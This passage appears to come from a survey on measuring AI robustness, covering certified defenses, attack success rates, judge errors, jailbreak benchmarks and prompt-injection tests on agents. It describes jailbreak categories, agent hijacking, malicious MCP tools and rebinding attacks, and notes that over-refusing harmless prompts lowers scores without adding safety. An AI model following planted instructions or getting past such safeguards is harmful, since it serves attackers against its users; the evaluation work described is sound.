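Developers can make proofs easier by training the network so that its bounds stay narrow, as Melis and colleagues did with the student. Progress at larger limits has been slow. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, well-tuned plain IBP training, which dates from before 2020, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28%, barely half a point below the student's. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several training methods over the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that recent advances were smaller than their developers' comparisons had suggested.

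Another approach is to limit how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the label depends on whether a score is positive, the score is 0.6, and moving the input by any distance moves the score by at most $K$ times as much, where $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant. An attacker then has to move the input by at least $0.6/K$ to change the label. The verifier can get an upper bound on $K$ by multiplying the bounds for the individual layers, but if each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024 and the certified radius shrinks to about 0.0006. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore uses networks in which no layer can increase a distance, and scales them to two billion parameters.

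### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. They used an ordinary classifier as a component, called the base classifier, and proved something about a vote among its answers. To certify a photograph, a tester:

1. adds random static to 100 copies of it and notes which label the base classifier gives most often;
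2. classifies another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how many get that label;
3. calculates $p$, a cautious lower bound on the true probability of that label;
4. abstains if $p$ is 0.5 or less, and otherwise certifies the label within an $L_2$ radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64.

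The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker moves the photograph, the noisy copies move with it, and some cross into the region of another label. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier which loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. If that classifier gives 90% of the copies the right label, its boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the photograph, and the attacker has to move the photograph that far to tie the vote. Any other base classifier with the same $p$ withstands a move at least as large.

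The radius shrinks quickly as the vote gets closer:

| $p$ | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ for $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.01 | abstains |

Abstaining doesn't always mean that the label is fragile. Suppose 45% of copies get one label and no other label gets more than 5%. The simpler formula abstains because it treats all the other labels as one, with a combined 55%. A fuller version, which also uses the runner-up's probability, gives a radius of 0.38.

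The number of copies matters because $p$ is a confidence bound rather than the observed share. If 90 out of 100 copies get the label, the tester can be 99.9% sure only that the true probability is above about 0.78, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 90,000 out of 100,000 get it, the radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 get it, the radius is only about 1.9 at this noise level. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates.

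More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 using noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. With $\sigma = 1$, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

Certifying one image from ImageNet took 110 seconds. An operator who can wait that long could certify images as they arrive. If the classifier certifies an incoming image at radius $R$, any tampering smaller than $R$ did not change its label, because the original image also lies within the certified region.

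### Certified accuracy on standard image tests

The table compares the best results on CIFAR-10. The two figures in each row come from different models, so the difference between them is not the gap for any single model.

| Limit | Best accuracy under attack | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71%, for a 2024 model | 40.39%, as listed in June 2026 |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 87.28%, for a 2024 model | 78.2%, published in May 2026 |

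The 40.39% is the result for SortNet, a network with a special Lipschitz design, in Melis and colleagues' comparison. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this limit. The 78.2% comes from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). Bunzel (2026) reports the 87.28% in *VanillaBench*, having taken it from RobustBench. The model with that score uses MeanSparse, the add-on whose apparent gains at 8/255 disappeared under an adapted attack, so the figure may be too high.

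On ImageNet, the best accuracy under AutoAttack is 62.12% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, also for a model with MeanSparse. Certificates on ImageNet cover much smaller changes. Changing every colour value of a standard ImageNet picture by 4/255 is an $L_2$ change of about 6, but Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% of images at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and, with a separately trained model, 22.4% at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% at a radius of 1 in 2019, but unlike Hu and colleagues they used sampling, which gives each certificate a small chance of error.

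### Certificates for language models

Text has no equally natural measure of small change, so these certificates usually limit how many characters or words the attacker may alter. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes in full, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are jailbroken. If each copy has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, a vote of eleven copies stops it about 98.8% of the time.

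That 80% depends on SmoothLLM's assumption that an attack stops working once some number $k$ of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that attacks fail with at least a stated probability after $k$ changes, and fits it to data from two known attacks. The resulting figures are more believable, but an attacker could devise a prompt that survives more changes than those two attacks do, and the guarantee would not apply to it. This is therefore a weaker kind of certificate than the ones for images.

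Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove random parts of the prompt and assume that the attacker can change only a limited number of parts. The guarantee comes from counting how many of the resulting copies the attacker's changes can affect. Suppose a harmful request has 100 words, each copy keeps 20 of them at random, and the model refuses 90% of the copies. If the attacker replaces two words, about 36% of the copies contain at least one replaced word. Even if the model had refused all of those copies before and now complied with them, it would still refuse 54% of the total. Replacing three words could affect about 49% of the copies, so a majority of refusals is no longer guaranteed. Rewriting the whole request far exceeds the limit, so the guarantee does not cover it.

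Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result comes from testing particular attacks and is not part of the guarantee.

Another language test, in VNN-COMP, requires the verifier to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, still recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot when they are rephrased. A large language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for a set of generated rephrasings. The proof does not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box or the language model that produces the numbers.

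### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues objected to small-change research in general because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. The radius of 0.64 in the worked example is about 163 grey levels, which would let an attacker change one pixel of the stop sign photograph by 163 levels or all 65,536 pixels by less than one level each. Changing every pixel by three levels, as in the first stop sign example, is nearly five times the radius. A sticker that covers a tenth of the picture and changes each pixel under it by 100 levels is about fifty times the radius.

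A proof about a more realistic kind of change can still cover only tiny changes. One VNN-COMP task is to check whether a classifier for indoor robots gives the same label when the camera moves, but it covers only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The objection is weaker for systems with few inputs. Another network in the competition, which advises pilots how to avoid collisions, has five inputs, and verifiers can check properties over wide ranges of flight conditions instead of around single examples. For some small control networks, the task is to prove a safety property over every possible state of the system.

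For image classifiers and language models, the objection is correct about exposure, since a carmaker can learn very little about stickers from a certified accuracy of 36% at eight grey levels. But a certificate is the only one of these measures that a new attack cannot lower. Better attackers lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score in Google DeepMind's test, but no new attack within eight grey levels can lower the student's 35.84% if the proofs are sound. Researchers can also use certificates as a fixed reference for checking whether an attack is working.

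Verifiers can have bugs, so a reported proof may be wrong. VNN-COMP therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly declare them safe. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round each result. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same question. They then began checking every counterexample against the exact limits.

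A smoothed classifier's certified radius does not guarantee that the classifier will give an answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can make the vote so close that the classifier abstains. This does not change the label, but it is still a problem if, for example, a car gets no answer about a stop sign.

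## Counting successful attacks on language models and agents

Robust accuracy and certificates both depend on a distance between the original input and the altered one. A small change to a photograph leaves the correct label unchanged, but no measure of distance between texts gives the same assurance. In the question "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?", changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two letters but reverses the correct answer. Translating the question into French changes nearly every word without changing the answer. Often there is also no original text to compare with, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud can word the request however he likes.

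Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, writes that methods from image research are hard to transfer because language models work with separate tokens and produce their output one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word near the start can lead to a completely different reply. Maloyan defines a metric for this process, based on how much the model's probabilities for each next token shift after a small change to the input, but counts successful attacks in the experiments, as most of the field does.

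The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the attacks reached, according to a judge. For $n$ goals,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is a goal, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, $r_i$ is what the model produced under attack, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts the goal as reached and 0 otherwise. The tester therefore has to choose the goals, the attack protocol (which attacks to run, on what settings, with how many attempts) and the judge. Changing any of the three changes the number.

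The name "attack success rate" is misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers on jailbreaks usually report the share of goals reached. Suppose a tester tries 50 wordings of each of ten harmful requests, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, all on the same four requests. Only 4% of the attacks worked, but they reached 40% of the goals. Some benchmarks count individual responses instead, so a reader has to check which figure is reported.

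### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASR with survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use those figures to estimate what would happen to other patients. An ASR is likewise an estimate of something beyond the experiment, namely the probability α that an attack succeeds on a goal of the kind the tester cares about. To define α, the tester has to state three things, each of which has only a rough substitute in the experiment:

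| | What the tester wants to know about | What the tester uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Harmful requests of a certain kind, and how often each occurs | A list of test prompts |
| Success | Breaches of a policy, as an expert would apply it | A judge, often another language model |
| Conditions | What the attacker can see, change and try | The attacks run and the model's settings |

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity validly. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the first condition. Jailbreak researchers have made similar comparisons, for example by giving one attack hundreds of attempts per request and another only one.

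Comparisons between topics have the same weakness. If a model complies with 60% of the test prompts about adult content and 20% of those about hate, the adult-content prompts may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept the comparison if both sets of prompts reflected what users of a deployed system actually ask. The difference would then show how the system behaves in ordinary use, but not which topic it is inherently worse at handling.

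A definition of a successful attack needs to be relevant to safety as well as precise. A tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such responses perfectly, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Maloyan shows that, for tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs, the attack success rate (ASR) approaches the model's true vulnerability to the tested family of attacks as the number of test cases grows. Adding more test cases does not measure the model's vulnerability to attacks outside that family.

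### "Harmful" prompts that are not harmful

Many test prompts are requests that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. The prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, were supposed to ask for things that major providers' usage policies forbid. Even without a jailbreak, models "failed" on 31% to 52% of them. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

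Much of this is due to the prompts. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering them breaks no policy on any reasonable reading.

Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the category of political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. Several prompts only ask whether the model can do a forbidden thing, such as helping to build an AI system for lobbying, so a model can answer "yes" without doing it.

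Harmless prompts raise the score of a safe model. If a share $h$ of the prompts are harmless, and the model answers all of them and the judge counts each answer as a success, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = h + (1-h)\,\alpha.$$

If two in ten test prompts are harmless, a perfectly safe model that answers them has an attack success rate of 20%. A developer could lower that rate by making the model refuse harmless questions, which would make it less useful and no safer. A high success rate on plain requests is therefore a good reason to read the prompts before drawing conclusions about the model.

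### What judge errors do to the score

Even with good prompts, a judge has to decide which responses count as successful attacks. The judge may be a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot help", a second language model that reads each response, or a person, though people are slow and expensive. All judges miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

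Suppose the tester collects one response per goal. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge counts a share TPR of those. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge counts a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the rate that the tester can expect to observe:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

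Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 scores 1,600 responses, of which 100 are real successes. It counts 90 of the real successes and 150 of the 1,500 failures as successes. More than half of the 240 reported successes are therefore false, and the reported success rate is 15%, although the true rate is about 6%.

A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

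$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{observed}} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} \approx 0.06.$$

When real successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the FPR were 0.08 instead of 0.10, the same 15% would imply a true rate of 8.5%. If it were 0.12, the true rate would be 3.8%. An error of two percentage points in the FPR thus changes the estimate by more than a third. The TPR matters less here, since lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the estimate only from about 6% to about 7%.

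Because of false positives, an observed attack success rate (ASR) may exceed the true one. Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, the judge recognizes 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the observed ASR is 46%. On model B, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the observed ASR is 60%. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The judge's false positive and false negative rates must each be the same for both models, or the tester must correct for them model by model.

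Real judges behave differently from one model to another. Developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored their attack with both a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. The rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

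A judge's error rate can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the model may answer with nonsense that a judge wrongly classifies as compliance. One team found that its judge had flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and, where it matters, for each attack, but few jailbreak studies do so.

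### How reliable the judges are

Developers of automated judges typically report high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, shows how far that agreement can fall when the responses come from attacks. The researchers tested four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They sent the requests plainly and also ran four attacks. The automated judge StrongREJECT flagged responses that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of those from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

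By the study's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses, about 22%, as harmful, though its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and about 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

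Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem. The researchers estimated the probability that one judge, JailJudge, scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

Adding more judges did not help either, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. On responses that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time, against 54% overall.

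The judges' near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases. People rated only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output and that any judge should recognise. Accuracy over all responses would be considerably higher. The sample also cannot be used to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. But ASR counts the flagged responses, so false alarms among them can greatly inflate it.

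To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied the observed ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In the example with 1,600 responses, precision is 90 out of 240, or 37.5%, and the corrected rate is 5.6%. This is slightly below the true rate of 6.25% because the method omits the ten successes that the judge missed. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, so it also picks up responses that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

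The study suggests counting a request as a success only after collecting several flagged responses to it. The researchers also selected 41 requests on which judges do better, and average accuracy rose to 70%. However, this selection leaves out the requests that are harder to judge, which may include important ones.

Raters also have to agree on what they are judging. The raters in this study counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would not work. A tester worried about real damage would count useless instructions as a failed attack and so report a lower success rate.

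### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, separates those two questions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 2 on legitimization, meaning how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and on enablement, meaning how much practical help it gives. For most topics, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that condemns burglary but explains in detail how to open a particular lock scores 0 on legitimization and 2 on enablement, so it is unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

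The team chose its goals from about 12,000 public prompts in MLCommons' safety benchmark, which it sent to 12 models. It kept a prompt if at least two models gave an unsafe response, which was evidence that the prompt asked for something harmful. Among those, it preferred prompts that most models handled safely, because an attack is a jailbreak only if it gets past a safeguard. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, or 264 in all. This process should exclude most of the kind of harmless prompts that concerned Chouldechova and colleagues, although the first step relied on an automated judge.

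The testers sent each request to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then after transforming it with published jailbreak techniques. The results cover eleven of the twelve techniques they ran, because the judge could not handle the other one properly. Each attack is a single message, and the attacker doesn't adapt it to the model's reply. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them.

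Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The resilience gap is the safe-response rate on plain requests minus the safe-response rate under attack:

$$88.92\% - 81.35\% = 7.57 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Here the ASR is the share of attacked responses that are unsafe, so if only one of eleven attacks on a request succeeds, that counts as one success and ten failures. An attacker who could try all eleven on each request would succeed on more than 18.65% of requests.

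The gap varied widely between topics:

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

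Models refused plain requests about violent crimes almost every time, yet they were about as vulnerable to attack on that topic as on the others. A buyer who saw only the plain-request column would think the models were much safer on violent crimes. Each plain-request figure is based on 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is three unsafe responses. The rise to 16.67% is too large to be chance, but chance could well explain the small negative gap for sexual content.

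Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more often than plain requests. Models may have refused the encoded requests, or some may have failed to decode them. If some failed to decode them, a more capable model might be easier to attack.

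#### How far the judge can be trusted

To check the automated judge, people labelled 859 responses to attacks. Nine reviewers independently rated the first 40. Their agreement was high on whether a response was unsafe (0.88), but lower on the two underlying scores, legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). A single reviewer labelled the other 819, so agreement was measured on less than 5% of the responses.

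Against these labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues chose it partly because it missed few unsafe responses, which they consider the more dangerous error. But those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. With an FPR of 0.379, the formula gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = 0.836\,\alpha + 0.379\,(1-\alpha),$$

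which is at least 37.9% even if no response is unsafe. The observed rate under attack was about half that. The judge must have made far fewer false alarms in the full run, probably because the run contained many more plain refusals than the labelled set did.

The true rate is therefore uncertain. If the judge caught 83.6% of unsafe responses in the full run and raised no false alarms, the observed rate of 18.65% would imply a true rate of about 22%. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, the true rate would be about 12%. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

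Subtracting one rate from the other removes some of the error. If the judge had the same error rates in both conditions, the formula would give

$$\text{observed gap} = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) \times \text{true gap},$$

so the benchmark would understate the damage that attacks do. However, Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge raises more false alarms on attacked responses, part of the measured gap comes from the judge.

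#### Negative gaps

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which have at most 31 billion parameters. Among the five larger ones, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

Maple and colleagues list several possible causes. The model may have failed to decode the transformed request and so given a harmless answer. It may have refused because the request was written in the style of a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. The judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer. Or the model may be robust. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, although their consequences are very different. For example, a model that could not decode a request may be able to after its next upgrade.

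The small gaps could also be due to chance. One model's plain-request rate is based on 264 responses. At a rate near 11%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about four percentage points either way, so a gap of 3.3 points is hard to distinguish from zero.

A tester could separate some of the causes by applying the same transformations to harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the style. Nonsense answers mean it has not understood them. Similarly, Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would be perfectly safe.

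The benchmark has one known unfairness. The team tuned its attack settings on three models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the models tested. One attack also used Qwen 2.5 7B to write prompts. The gap measured for that model may therefore be too high.

#### Grades

The benchmark grades each model on its rate of unsafe responses, mostly by dividing that rate by a fixed reference model's rate. The reference is the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests.

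| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses unsafe |
| Very Good | At most half the reference model's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

Every grade except "Excellent" depends on the reference. "Good" means about as safe as one particular small model, which may not be safe enough for a given use.

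Maple and colleagues expect relative grading to cancel out part of the judge's error, but false alarms also move the ratio closer to one. Suppose 4% of one model's responses and 10% of the reference model's are truly unsafe. The ratio is 0.4, which is graded "Very Good". If the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 5% of the safe ones, the observed rates are 8.8% and 14.5%. The ratio rises to 0.61 and the grade drops to "Good".

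The benchmark's average gap fell from 19.8 points in the previous version to 7.57 in the current one. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the drop does not show that models have become safer.

### Agents

An agent sends messages, edits files and makes payments, so a tester can often check in its records whether an attack worked. The tester also has to measure whether the agent still does its job. AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces mentioned earlier, therefore uses three rates:

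- Task completion without attack is the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes when nobody interferes.
- Task completion under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attacker-goal success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This is the ASR for agents.

The last two need not add up to 100%. Suppose an assistant finishes 80 of 100 tasks when not under attack. Under attack, it finishes 48 properly, carries out the attacker's instruction in 20 runs, and does neither in 32, perhaps because the planted text confused it. The attacker-goal success of 20% omits those 32 failures, which would matter to an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work. An assistant that stops whenever it sees anything odd could have an ASR of zero and still be useless. Progent's loss of completed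 tasks was a milder example of this problem.

An attack can also partly succeed. Maple and colleagues mention WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, which separately measures how often an attack diverts the agent from the user's task and how often the attacker's plan is completed. An agent that follows a planted instruction to open a settings page, then gets lost, has been diverted but has done no damage yet. A more capable agent might have completed the plan, so the diversion rate is a better guide to future risk, while the completion rate is a better guide to present harm.

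The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test for "agent hijacking", its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. In January 2025 it advised testers to look at the success rate for each attacker goal as well as the average. An average of 20% over five goals could mean that each succeeds a fifth of the time, or that one always succeeds and the others never do. In the second case, the severity depends on whether the successful goal is sending a harmless message or stealing a database.

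#### Checking records or asking a judge

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the scoring method affects the result. It tests agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools, and changes only the model while keeping the surrounding software the same. It includes 25 types of attack, each in five variants, and the researchers ran every variant three times on nine models.

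For ten types of attack, a program checks the records for a specific event, such as a call to a forbidden tool. Whether the other fifteen types succeed depends on what the response means, so a language model judges them. In one attack that the program checks, a malicious tool reports that all went well while it gives the attacker remote access to the computer. The model's final answer looks fine, and the break-in appears only in the records.

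To compare the methods, Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attacks both ways on four models:

| Model | ASR from records | ASR from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The method changed which model looked worst, from Gemini 3.1 with records to Grok 4.3 with a judge. But each percentage comes from only 30 runs, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single run, and the two means differ by only eight runs out of 120.

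A judge may count more successes because it recognises some that the program was not written to look for, or because it raises false alarms. These results don't show which. Judges also disagree with each other. When GPT-5.5 rescored the judged trials of the main benchmark, it gave the same verdict as the original judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 84.2% of 1,892 cases. Checking the records is better when success leaves a clear trace, such as a contract leaving a mailbox, provided the tester has thought of all the ways it could leave.

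#### What the model could have prevented

Across all 25 attack types in COPEX, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 64.4%, with model means ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Models have no chance to resist some of these attacks. In MCP rebinding, for example, the attacker redirects the network connection between the agent and its tools. This succeeded every time on every model because it happens where the model cannot see it. Hiding a malicious tool behind the name of a legitimate one succeeded in only 0.7% of trials.

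A company that runs an agent needs to know about both the attacks a model could resist and those no model could, because an attacker will use whichever works. Someone choosing between models should leave out the second kind, since they raise every model's score equally. Defences also work better against some attacks than others. Scanning the user's request and all the text from tools cut the mean attack success rate on eight of the attack types from 80.6% to 41.2%, but MCP rebinding still succeeded every time.

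Birhan and colleagues add that ASR measures what happens after an attack has reached the agent, but not how likely anyone is to launch it or what it would cost them.

### The figures in system cards

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold. The model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

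OpenAI averages these figures over individual queries. They measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the earlier figure. The attacks come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI also trains its models to resist. A model may do better against an attacker it has trained with than against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI guards against this in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by taking half of them from an attacker that it kept out of training.

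Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, calls the model Anthropic's most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browsing separately, which is useful because an average can hide large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen.

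The table shows these results alongside those for two other models. The Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's system card, and is less certain than the others. The Gemini figure comes from Google DeepMind's test with teams of attacking agents.

| Model | Setting and protocol | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections by GPT-Red, averaged over queries | 3.77% |
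| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections by GPT-Red, averaged over queries | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
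| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 agent scenarios, 320 attempts each, product protections off | 34% of scenarios |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the three companies. OpenAI's figure is a share of queries, while Google DeepMind's is a share of scenarios in which at least one of 320 attempts worked, and repeated attempts raise the second kind of figure much faster. The attackers, tasks and protections also differ. The two GPT rows are comparable because OpenAI ran the same evaluation on both models. The two rows for Opus 4.6 without safeguards can also be compared to see how much the setting matters.

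Even one developer's figures are hard to compare over time. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models score near the maximum, and scores on its test of direct attacks are now also near the maximum, at 99.99%.

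## Counting attempts and pricing the attacker's effort

An attacker whose request fails can usually send it again. Language models pick each token partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the next try. ASR@N accounts for this by measuring the share of attack goals reached at least once in N attempts. It can be far higher than the single-attempt success rate, and the size of the gap depends on how the successes are spread over the requests.

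Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to each of two models, and both have an ASR@1 of 1%. Model A gives way to every request with probability 0.01. Model B always gives way to one particular request and never to the other 99. If $\theta_i$ is the probability that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds, $K$ is the number of requests and the attempts are independent, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right].$$

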